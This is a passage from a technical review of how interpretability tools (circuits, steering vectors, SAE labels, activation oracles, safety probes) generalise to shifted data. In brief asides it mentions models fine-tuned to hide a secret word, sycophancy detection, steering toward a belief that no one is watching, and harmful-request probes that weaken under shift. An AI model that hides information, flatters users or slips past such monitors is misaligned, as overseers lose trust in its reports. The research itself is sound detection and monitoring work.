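| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The 136 pairs give 272 transfers, counting each direction separately, and 172 of them succeeded. Entity binding in two models accounts for 101 of the pairs, and each variant appears in several pairs, so these totals are a poor guide to how well circuits for other tasks would transfer.

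Transfer can be one-way when one circuit contains most of the components that matter in the other, plus additional ones. On Llama, the circuit found on three-person IOI prompts scored 0.98 on two-person prompts, compared with 0.90 for the circuit found on those prompts. The two-person circuit scored only 0.57 on three-person prompts, compared with 0.98 for the circuit found on them. Starting with the harder three-person prompts would have produced the more widely useful circuit here.

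The largest failures came from changing which item the question asks about. In one set of entity-binding prompts, a sentence lists eight objects in eight boxes. On Qwen, the circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, 0.66 below the reference's 0.93. Rai and colleagues say the circuit scored 0.93 on the prompts it was found on, but their full results list 0.80. The same circuit scored at least 0.68 on questions about the second to seventh objects, so testing it only on those would have given little sign of its failure on the eighth.

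In the other direction, the eighth-object circuit scored 1.22 on questions about the first object. This counts as a success because the rule penalises only scores below the reference. A circuit found with eight boxes also counts as transferring to prompts with two, although its score there is 1.98, almost twice the effect in the full model. The table therefore shows how often a circuit recovers enough of the model's preference for the right answer on new prompts, which is easier than matching that preference.

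Rai and colleagues treat the seven pairs that failed in both directions as their strongest evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for the same task. Replacing names with letters caused a failure in both directions on all three models, and the three entity-binding pairs all involve the eighth object. Some of these failures are narrow. In one direction of one pair, the shortfall was 0.059 and the floor was 0.053. The floor also accounts only for the choice of test prompts, so repeating the search on 600 other prompts might change some verdicts.

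### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Repeating the search can change the circuit a lot. Rai and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number in at least one of them. Circuits found on separate halves of the same variant's data had an overlap of 0.58. The median overlap between two variants' circuits was 0.54 when the circuits transferred both ways and 0.45 when they transferred neither way. Most of the structural difference between two variants' circuits could therefore come from the search.

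In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with a copying task. A model sees A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to predict D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, and added a control sample with the natural mix of frequencies. They ran three searches in each of these five conditions on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

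Circuits from different bands had different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger. But edges found in only one band's circuit also helped on other bands. A core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many equivalent circuits. As a check, they trained small models to use different components for two rules, and their tests detected the difference.

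These results agree with those of Rai and colleagues on sequence completion, another copying task, where all nine pairs transferred both ways. They also show that a failed transfer is much better evidence of a different mechanism than a different list of edges is.

The way researchers score a circuit can also hide a failure. Many studies keep every edge leaving a component if the circuit includes at least one of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the circuit's chosen edges. In a frozen test, the extra edges could include some that matter on the target prompts, so the scoring rule has to stay fixed and keep only the chosen edges.

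### A circuit can pass by containing two mechanisms

Even a circuit that works on very different prompts may not describe a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues searched for a circuit on a half-and-half mixture of addition and entity-binding prompts, then scored it on each task separately. On Llama, the results were:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
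|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each of the three circuits contains 5% of the model's edges. Of the edges in the mixed circuit, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit is therefore mostly a combination of the other two, though one could easily take its high scores on both tasks as evidence of a shared mechanism.

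Mixing doesn't always produce this result. The circuit found from the same mixture using a cruder estimate of each edge's contribution scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding.

Both tasks were in the source data, so the good scores are not evidence of transfer to a new task. A frozen test can have the same problem. If the source prompts already involve several mechanisms, one of them may happen to cover the target and let the circuit pass.

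Rai and colleagues try to separate mechanisms by grouping prompts on which similar edges matter, then finding a circuit for each group. For the seven pairs that failed both ways, nearly all prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently better separated than circuits from random groups. Using several circuits also requires a rule for choosing which one to apply to a new prompt. The researchers leave that rule to future work, and a frozen test would have to set it in advance, along with the circuits.

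### Simplified models

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) showed that a simplified version of a model can match the original almost perfectly on familiar data but diverge from it on new data. The researchers trained small two-layer models on sequences of nested brackets to predict closing brackets that came at least ten positions after their matching opening brackets.

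The researchers simplified the second layer's attention. Each token has a query vector and a key vector, and the model draws most on the earlier tokens whose keys best match the current token's query. Using 1,000 training sequences, the researchers kept only the main directions of these vectors. In a second version, they clustered the vectors and replaced each one with its cluster's centre. They tested both versions on new arrangements of brackets and on deeper nesting.

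With only four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements. On new ones, the original's predictions were still almost always right, but the simplified model's often differed from them. A researcher who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalises. This is surprising because people often expect simpler models to generalise better.

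A third simplification made each token attend only to its single best match. The simplified version matched the original well except on deeper nesting, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version did slightly better. This change involved no fitting to data, so an approximation can fail on a target even without frozen components fitted on source data.

Friedman and colleagues also found gaps in larger models trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages. The gaps varied with what the model had to predict, and they suggest the gaps are larger when the model must use one feature precisely, as in matching brackets.

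Researchers have since asked the same question about tools fitted to ordinary language models. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso showed in 2024 that the best-known IOI circuit can fail systematically on some harmless inputs. The evidence on dictionaries is less consistent. Lim and colleagues found that only one of six transcoder scores fell below its source level. Friedman's result therefore shows that a gap can occur, but it doesn't predict how large the gap will be for a particular tool.

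### Steering vectors under changed prompts

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested steering on 40 datasets and two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. Each dataset covers one behaviour, such as expressing a belief that no humans are watching, and consists of questions with two answers. Each steering vector is the difference between the activations for the two answers, averaged over the questions.

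The logit difference is the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. **Steerability** is the slope of a straight line fitted to this difference against the multiple of the vector added. If multiples of −1, 0 and 1 give average differences of −2, 0 and 2, the steerability is 2.

For the shifted tests, they added instructions to the prompt that encourage or discourage the behaviour. They then calculated **relative steerability** by dividing the steerability of the original vector by that of a new vector made from the changed prompts. For example, if the original vector has a slope of 1.0 and the new one has a slope of 1.6, relative steerability is about 0.63. They left out cases where the new vector's slope was below 0.25, since dividing by such a small number mostly magnifies noise.

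Across datasets, the rank correlation between steerability on the original prompts and on the changed ones was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen, so the behaviours that were easiest to steer mostly stayed the easiest. Rank correlation doesn't measure whether the vectors kept their strength, because it would be 1 even if steerability fell by half on every dataset. On average, steerability was lower on the changed prompts, particularly for Qwen, and the vectors transferred badly for several behaviours.

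Steering vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly on the two kinds of prompt. The correlation between the difference in behaviour and relative steerability was −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen, so similar behaviour only weakly predicts transfer. Even a weak relationship is inconvenient, because people often want to steer a model towards behaviour it would not otherwise show.

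Many vectors were already unreliable before the shift. On several datasets, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half of the questions, which an average slope can hide. Part of the variation depended on whether the desired answer was labelled A or B, or was "Yes" or "No", even though the researchers had balanced these labels when making the vectors. A held-out test should therefore report the share of examples that move the wrong way, so that readers don't attribute existing failures to the shift.

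Tan and colleagues point out that any smooth function is roughly linear over a small enough region. A steering vector's success on the source data may therefore be evidence only that adding it has the intended effect near the activations from that data. To work on all prompts, the vector must have that effect over a much larger region.

In a later master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for signs of unreliability in the data used to make the vector, testing 36 of these behaviours on the same Llama model. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences for individual questions pointed in similar directions. For example, if two questions give differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1), the steering vector is their average, (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. Differences of (3, 9) and (3, −9)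 give the same steering vector, but it represents them much less well, with a cosine similarity of only 0.32.

Steering was also more reliable when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the vector. A user can check both this separation and the agreement among source examples before steering. These checks may be less useful for predicting transfer, since source examples could agree closely just because all the prompts have the same format.

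Braun also made vectors from seven types of prompt. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, so a low cosine similarity between two vectors doesn't show that one of them will fail. He concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction is a poor approximation to how the model represents the behaviour. Tan and colleagues suggest other possible reasons, such as poor data or a dataset that combines several behaviours the model treats separately. In the last case, averaging would cause much the same problem as it does for circuits.

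### Do causal features predict errors under shift?

The best results in this area come from using a known mechanism to predict when a model will be wrong. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with five tasks:

- IOI, where the model names the person who is mentioned only once.
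- PriceTag, where it decides whether a price lies between two limits.
- RAVEL, a dataset of facts about entities, from which they used cities and their countries.
- MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions.
- UnlearnHP, where a system prompt tells the model to pretend it doesn't know the Harry Potter books, and a user then asks which book a passage comes from.

Their main method, **counterfactual simulation**, starts from a hypothesis about how the model solves the task. For IOI, the hypothesis is that the model first works out whether the name it needs came first or second in the sentence, then outputs the name in that position. Using source prompts that the model answered correctly, the researchers look for a small part of the activations that holds this position and changes the answer as expected when copied from one prompt into another.

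For example, the answer to a prompt about Mary and John might be the first name, Mary, while the answer to one about Anna and Tom is the second name, Tom. Copying the position from the first prompt into the second should change the second answer from Tom to Anna. To check the model's answer to a new prompt, the researchers copy the position from that prompt into several source prompts that the model answered correctly. If the effects often differ from what the new answer implies, they predict that the new answer is wrong.

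They compared this with the model's confidence and with linear probes trained to predict whether an answer is correct. They fitted everything on source data and chose the settings on source validation data, so the scores on changed prompts come from frozen components. The table gives the AUROC for six of the ten shifted settings. For confidence, it shows the best of four versions in each setting, which favours confidence because that choice uses target scores.

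| Task and change | Confidence | Probe on last token | Probe on causal feature | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
| PriceTag, different currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| RAVEL, Japanese template | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.910 | 0.939 |
| RAVEL, different worked examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, extra misleading option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
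| UnlearnHP, reworded question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in 8 of the 10 settings. Its leads on the Japanese template and the reworded UnlearnHP question are small compared with the variation between runs, but the leads on IOI and PriceTag are large.

Held-out scores would have led to the wrong choice of method on PriceTag. The last-token probe had a higher AUROC than counterfactual simulation on source prompts (0.955 versus 0.907), but a much lower one after the currency sign changed (0.627 versus 0.856).

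The two probe columns use the same type of probe, so the difference between them shows how much choosing a causal feature helps. On MMLU and UnlearnHP the causal feature is at the last token anyway, so the scores are almost equal. On the other three tasks, the probe on the causal feature did better in all six shifted settings, by an average of 0.11. However, on the reworded IOI prompt, a probe on activations outside the causal feature scored 0.749, while the causal one scored 0.665. On IOI with Chinese names, most of the improvement over confidence came from the simulation rather than from choosing a causal feature.

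Another test on RAVEL varied how much the prompt misled the model. Each prompt gave two cities from one country as worked examples, then asked about a city in another country. With examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and the best confidence measure had an AUROC of 0.933. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the AUROC to 0.739. Counterfactual simulation had an AUROC of 0.932 with the Vietnam examples and 0.931 with the Suriname examples.

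The method takes more compute than a probe, because each prediction requires several extra runs of the model. It also requires a good hypothesis about the mechanism. For MMLU, Huang and colleagues had only a partial hypothesis, about how the model selects an option, and confidence did slightly better than the simulation on source prompts (0.810 against 0.785).

Their shifts also left the correct way to solve each task unchanged, which suits a method that checks for one mechanism. If a model switched to a different mechanism that also worked, the method could flag right answers as wrong. Rai and colleagues' results suggest this could happen. On IOI prompts with letters instead of names, Llama answered every question correctly, but the circuit found on names fell short of the reference by 0.14.

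## Do written explanations of features hold on new text?

A written label can fit the texts it was based on and still poorly predict when the latent activates on other texts. The usual scores can miss this because they mostly check whether a latent's activations match its label, and do little to check whether the latent activates on all the text the label describes.

### How do researchers write and score a label?

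To label a latent, a language model summarises passages that activate it, often the ones that do so most strongly. A judge model then uses the label to predict the latent's activity on other passages. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, describe three versions of this test:

- In simulation, the judge predicts how strongly each token activates the latent.
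- In detection, it predicts whether anything in a passage activates the latent.
- In fuzzing, it predicts whether one highlighted token does.

Testing a label on new passages from the same collection is a held-out test. A frozen test changes only the passages. It keeps the same label, judge and judge's prompt, as well as the same describing model, with its prompt and the rule for choosing its examples. Paulo and Belrose note that the number and type of examples can affect the score. If someone rewrites a label after seeing the target passages, the new label is a target-fitted reference.

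A low score can mean the label is wrong or the latent has no clear meaning. To tell these apart, Paulo and Belrose also tested latents without labels, by showing people four passages that activate a latent and one that doesn't. On 105 latents, people found the odd one out 64% of the time, versus 20% by chance. They were right 78% of the time when the passages came from the strongest activations. A label based on the strongest activations therefore covers the part of a latent's behaviour that is easiest to describe.

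### The BERT illusion

The first clear warning came from Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They gave BERT, an early Google language model, 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels. They picked neurons in the last layer at random and, for each neuron, looked at the ten sentences in a collection that activated it most.

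Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each of three text collections. Its top sentences from Quora asked about the meaning of songs, those from the question-answering passages began with a date, and those from the novels described a character taking out an object such as a business card.

To check that they weren't imagining such patterns, the researchers annotated sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were a neuron's top sentences and which were random. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the top-sentence sets and 14% of the random sets. Across the four collections, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

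They also found patterns for 82% of randomly chosen directions, so a readable pattern is weak evidence that the model uses a direction. SAEs with random parts can also get high explanation scores.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activation space. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to come from the same cluster and resemble one another. The four collections also occupy largely separate regions of the space, so the furthest cluster in one collection may be unrelated to the furthest cluster in another.

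The researchers interpreted each neuron afresh on each collection instead of carrying a label over, so this was not quite a frozen test. The ranges of activation values for the top ten sentences overlapped in only 38% of comparisons between collections. In the rest, one collection's top sentences all activated the neuron more than the other's did. In those cases, a label from the first collection could be right about what activates the neuron most but useless for predicting its activity in the second.

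Within a single collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 23 to 30% of word–neuron pairs. This happened in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, far more than chance would produce.

Mixing text collections before choosing the top examples helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) relies on this method, and its top examples for each neuron came from at least two parts of the Pile. It acknowledges that a neuron could still reach its maximum in only one kind of text.

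### Why can an accurate label miss most cases?

In a made-up collection of 100,000 web sentences, 1,000 are about diseases. A latent labelled "diseases" activates on 300 of these and on 15 other sentences. Its precision, the share of its activations that fit the label, is 300/315, or 95%. Its recall, the share of disease sentences that activate it, is 30%. Someone who reads only the sentences that activate the latent will see the high precision but not the 700 disease sentences that fail to activate it.

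A detection score can also hide the misses. Suppose the judge sees equal numbers of active and inactive sentences and predicts activity whenever a sentence is about a disease. It is right on 95% of the active sentences. Only 0.7% of the inactive sentences are about diseases, so it is right on over 99% of them, and its score is 97%.

The table adds a target of medical notes, half of them about diseases. The latent activates on the same fraction of each kind of sentence as before.

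| | Web sentences | Medical notes |
|---|---|---|
| About diseases | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| About diseases and active | 300 | 15,000 |
| Active on anything else | 15 | 8 |
| Precision | 95.2% | 99.9% |
| Recall | 30% | 30% |
| Detection score | 97.3% | 79.4% |

The detection score falls because 41% of the inactive medical notes are about diseases. The label and the latent haven't changed, but the new mix of sentences reveals an existing weakness.

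Measuring recall requires texts selected without checking whether they activate the latent. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) generated such texts by showing GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a latent and asking for ten new texts with the same property. **Feature sensitivity** is the fraction of the new texts that activate the latent.

In a test of a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents, most latents scored well on sensitivity. But of the 1,347 latents with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Each sensitivity score is based on only ten texts, so some of these low scores are probably noise. A latent with a true sensitivity of 0.7 would score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time.

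The quality of the generated texts doesn't seem to explain the failures. In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it.

One known cause of low sensitivity is that a more specific latent activates in place of a general one. For example, a latent for mathematics may stay inactive on a text about algebra while a latent for algebra activates. This may partly explain why Tian and colleagues found lower average sensitivity in larger dictionaries.

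The share of interpretable latents with low sensitivity, 6%, may not hold for the whole dictionary. Tian and colleagues excluded rare latents and those that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples, which left 2,061 of the 10,000 they sampled.

The method omits the written label so that it tests only the latent. In early trials, adding an automated description to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent. *SAEExplainer* (2026) discusses a latent that Neuronpedia, a public website of labelled latents, described as responding to web development instructions. Texts written from that label did not activate the latent, but texts written from a narrower label, which named the Dart programming language and some of its objects, activated it strongly.

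### The same sentences in another language

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) is the most direct test of existing labels on new text. It uses 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other, so the script can change while the words stay the same.

Karne selected latents of Gemma 3 27B that were active at the end of both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose Neuronpedia labels described content rather than wording or language. The table shows how often these latents were inactive on other versions of the same sentence.

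| Layer | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

The selection favours English and Russian because every latent had already been active on a sentence in each, so Karne treats the gap between these languages and Serbian as an upper bound. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this bias. At layer 53, the latents missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin. Karne suggests this is because Serbian Cyrillic is rarer in training text. Another possibility is that a related latent activated instead, but the study did not check this.

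These misses come mainly from the latents rather than from badly worded labels. The pattern was the same with labels from two language models, and it held when latents with labels about wording or language were included. Rewriting the label "political leaders" would not make its latent activate on the Cyrillic sentence it missed. A more accurate label would have to name the languages in which it was tested.

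### Models trained to explain activations

Researchers can train a language model, or explainer, to describe a vector from another model's activations in words, instead of labelling latents one at a time. The explainer writes a new answer for each vector, so a frozen test has to fix its weights, the question it is asked, and the layer and tokens the vectors come from.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained explainers of this kind on about a million examples. The tasks were answering questions about system prompts, answering yes/no questions from seven classification datasets, and predicting nearby text. They then tested the oracles on seven other classification datasets:

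- the language of a text
- the topic of a news article
- whether a sentence is about one person or several
- whether a headline is about Donald Trump
- whether a headline is about Barack Obama
- whether a headline is about China
- whether a historical figure is male

Each test used the activation of a single token near the end of the text. The oracles did better than untrained models, which were near chance. But some of these tasks resemble the training tasks, which included asking whether a text was about a male person. An oracle could also recover the words of a headline from the activation and use them to answer, without learning anything further about the model's computation.

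Karvonen and colleagues ruled this out by fine-tuning models on biographies of 100 fictional people, then giving the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. When asked for facts such as the person's favourite food, the oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Each oracle had been trained only on activations from the original model, so the experiment also tests transfer to a fine-tuned one. The best possible score is unclear because the fine-tuned models answered yes/no questions about these facts at close to chance.

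In another test, fine-tuned models hid a secret word. The oracle found it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The setup was not completely frozen, because the researchers wrote two questions for each task and used validation prompts from that task to choose between them.

The choice of layer can matter even more. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B was right 6% of the time with activations from halfway through the model and 41% of the time with activations from three-quarters of the way through. The oracle had been trained on activations from both depths.

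A fixed yes/no answer has the same problem as a fixed threshold. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) reports that, at detecting sycophancy, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUROC of 0.83. It nearly always answered "No", but the relative scores of "Yes" and "No" still separated sycophantic from non-sycophantic cases well.

Oracle answers also contain invented details. One remedy is to ask several times and keep an answer only when most of the responses agree. On the secret-word task, requiring 80% agreement among ten responses raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold.

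### New text or a new kind of vector?

An explainer can be tested on new text, a new kind of vector, or both. An SAE direction is meant to represent one concept, while a full activation combines many, and the difference between two activations contains only what changed between two inputs. An explainer that works on new SAE directions may therefore fail on full activations or activation differences.

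In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B. They trained explainers only on SAE directions and their Neuronpedia labels, then applied them unchanged to full activations from web text and to activation differences between pairs of factual prompts. The table gives the simulation score, the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

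| Explainer | New SAE directions | Full activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 0.451 | 0.497 | 0.320 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 0.364 | 0.433 | 0.210 |
| Label of the most similar training direction | 0.337 | 0.389 | 0.185 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 0.406 | 0.211 | 0.123 |

The trained Llama explainer beat both baselines on every kind of vector, so what it learned carried over. It scored higher on full activations than on SAE directions, but so did the baselines, so the higher score doesn't show that it explains full activations better. Its lower score on difference vectors is equally hard to interpret, because the baselines also fell and the source of text changed along with the kind of vector.

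The Qwen explainer scored only 0.045 below Llama on new SAE directions but 0.286 below it on full activations, where it did worse than both baselines. A test on held-out SAE directions alone would have missed most of this gap. The linear map that converts Llama's vectors to Qwen's size may be part of the cause, because Li and colleagues had fitted it only on SAE directions. For a larger Llama explainer, first fitting the map to ordinary activations raised the score on full activations from 0.126 to 0.338. That fit used web text from the same collection as the test, so the 0.338 doesn't show how well a frozen explainer handles a new kind of vector.

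Li and colleagues also trained the judge on SAE labels, so it may be less reliable for full activations and differences.

A smaller change is to keep the model and layer but switch to another dictionary. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an explainer on a dictionary of about 262,000 latents and applied it unchanged to one of about 65,000. On general samples of latents, its agreement with Neuronpedia labels rose from 52–56% to 64–66%. On low-numbered latents, which these dictionaries are trained to prioritise, agreement fell from 80.5% to 56.5%.

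Some directions in the two dictionaries may be nearly identical, which would make this transfer easier than it looks. Meng and colleagues caution that agreement with a reference label doesn't show that an explanation is correct. The reference labels come from top-activating passages, so an explainer could reproduce a label that misses most cases and still get a perfect score.

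## What may be concluded from a pass or a failure?

A failed frozen test shows that a tool did not carry over to the target, but not which part was at fault, or even whether the fault was in the tool. People often conclude too much from a pass, because a tool can keep its score without describing the model correctly.

### Which component failed?

Researchers can look for the faulty component by refitting components on target data, one after another, and measuring how much of the lost score returns. A hypothetical detector, for example, adds the pre-threshold values of two SAE latents, A and B, and raises an alarm when the sum is above 0. On source data, each latent averages +1 on positive examples and −1 on negative ones. Within each class, the values are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The detector's balanced accuracy on source data is 92.1%.

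On the target, A behaves as before, but B averages +1.5 in both classes, so it carries no information about the class and raises every score. A third latent, C, did not separate the source classes and so was not selected in the source search, but on the target it separates the classes as well as A does. The table shows balanced accuracy on target examples held out from the refits.

| Refitted so far | What changes | Balanced accuracy |
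|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 66.2% |
| Threshold | It moves from 0 to 1.5 | 76.0% |
| Also the probe weights | B gets a weight of zero | 84.1% |
| Also the choice of latents | C replaces B | 92.1% |
| Also the decoder | No effect, because the probe reads the encoder's output | 92.1% |
| Also the rest of the dictionary | Two better latents, averaging +1.25 and −1.25 | 96.1% |

Reading the table from top to bottom attributes about 10 points of the loss to the threshold and 8 to the probe weights. But if the researcher had refitted the weights first and left the threshold at 0, accuracy would have risen to 84.1%, and moving the threshold afterwards would have added nothing. Either refit corrects for the upward push from B, so the gain from that correction is attributed to whichever comes first. Only the joint gain of 18 points is the same in either order.

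Some refits also require others. New latents need new weights, and a new dictionary needs a new choice of latents. A researcher who went straight to a new dictionary would see a gain of 30 points and might attribute all of it to replacing the dictionary, although refitting only the latents and weights would have recovered 26 of those points. It is therefore sensible to refit the weights first, then the choice of latents, and then the dictionary, to find the smallest repair that works.

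The new dictionary also raises the detector's score above its source score of 92.1%, so it must do more than undo the shift's effect. A fair comparison would give the source the same extra training. The decoder matters when the claim concerns reconstructions or steering, and testing it requires a faithfulness score rather than a detection score.

In a real failure, several components can be wrong at once. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models. The training set, XSTest, has 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, as in killing a Python process and killing a person. The main test set under shift was OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19 to 34%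 of the toxic OR-Bench prompts.

A new threshold would not have fixed these probes, because they also ranked prompts less accurately on OR-Bench. Their AUROCs fell from 0.878 to 0.931 on unseen types of XSTest prompt to between 0.669 and 0.840 on OR-Bench. If the scores in each class are normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold low enough to catch 90% of the toxic prompts would also flag roughly 45 to 75% of the harmless ones. New probe weights might have helped, but Tsatsos did not fit any to OR-Bench.

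### A precedent from image models

Researchers working on image classifiers have used this kind of refit since 2022. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied networks that had learned to rely on backgrounds. In the Waterbirds dataset, which consists of birds pasted onto landscapes, 95% of training images show a waterbird on water or a landbird on land. A network trained on it correctly classified only 73.8% of images from its worst combination of bird and background. With the birds on plain grey backgrounds, the same network's worst accuracy was 93.7%. It had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave the background too much weight.

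Retraining only the network's last layer, on a small set with balanced combinations, matched or beat more complicated methods. In a harder test, each image had an easy digit in its top half and the object the network was meant to classify in its bottom half. When the two always agreed in training, the network got every image wrong in at least one of the mismatched groups. In two of three versions of the task, a classifier fitted to the network's late activations could still identify the object accurately.

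A failed refit at one layer doesn't show that the model lacks the information. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, found that networks sometimes discard the important attribute before the last layer, and that refitting on features from all layers gave better results.

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) concludes that the gains from last-layer retraining come mainly from better group balance in the retraining data. Refitting a component on target data likewise changes both the component and the mix of examples. Repeating the refit on source data with the target's class balance would help separate the effects of these two changes.

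### Was the tool at fault at all?

Even a careful series of refits starts from the assumption that the tool failed. Three other explanations need their own controls:

| Explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The model itself makes mistakes on the target | Score the tool separately on examples that the model handles correctly |
| The label means something else there | Relabel a sample by the source's rule, or score against a second label |
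| These activations do not contain the answer | Fit a target-fitted reference, at several layers |

A probe can only detect information that the model has computed. If a model loses track of a long conversation, its activations may no longer encode the fact that an earlier message was harmful. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes struggle with long inputs and with conversations of many turns, which it says should be less surprising given that language models do too.

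If a probe had an AUROC of 0.92 on the long conversations that the model handles correctly and 0.55 on the rest, most of the probe's failure would coincide with the model's own mistakes. But the conversations the model handles correctly may also be easier for any detector, so the simple baseline needs to be scored on the same subset.

Changing the label can change a probe's score a lot, even when the probe and the model's answers stay the same. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, tested probes that predict whether a language model's answer is right. Their measure, the prediction-rejection ratio, is 1 if a probe ranks answers by quality as well as possible and 0 if it does no better than chance. They compared labels from AlignScore, a small model that checks an answer against a reference answer, with labels from a larger language model. The table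 gives the results on Llama-3.1-8B for one probe trained with AlignScore labels.

| Test data | Scored with AlignScore | Scored with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers, held-out test | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Long answers, dataset left out of training | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Short answers, held-out test | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Short answers, trained on other tasks | 0.35 | 0.48 |

On long answers, the choice of label barely affects the held-out score, but on a new dataset it determines whether the probe looks useless or merely weak.

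A reference fitted on the target data cannot rule out that the label's meaning changed between source and target. If the reference scores 0.95 and the frozen probe scores 0.60, the probe may have learned the wrong cue, or the reference may have learned a different property with the same name. Relabelling a sample of the target data by the source's rule would distinguish these two cases. OR-Bench raises the same doubt, because its labels come from its own moderation procedure, while XSTest's are based on what a well-adjusted model should refuse. Tsatsos therefore limits the conclusions to those labels.

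When Stacey and colleagues fitted linear probes to each distribution separately, the probes still performed well. The activations therefore still contained the answer, but their relationship to correctness had changed.

### What does a pass support?

A pass shows at most that this pipeline, at these settings, kept this score on these targets. Tsatsos also tested the unchanged probes on two successors of each base model: the developer's chat version, and a reasoning model fine-tuned on text written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. AUROC on OR-Bench changed by between −0.015 and +0.053, so in these eight cases the ranking remained about as good after the change of model.

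Some scores that held up under transfer were poor. The Llama probe had an AUROC of 0.669 on the base model and about 0.71 on the reasoning model, while a classifier that saw only short sequences of characters from the prompt scored 0.640. The probe passed the test of transfer between models, but it predicted this target only a little better than the prompt text alone.

The probes' default threshold did worse than their ranking. At that threshold, they flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38 to 68% on the reasoning models.

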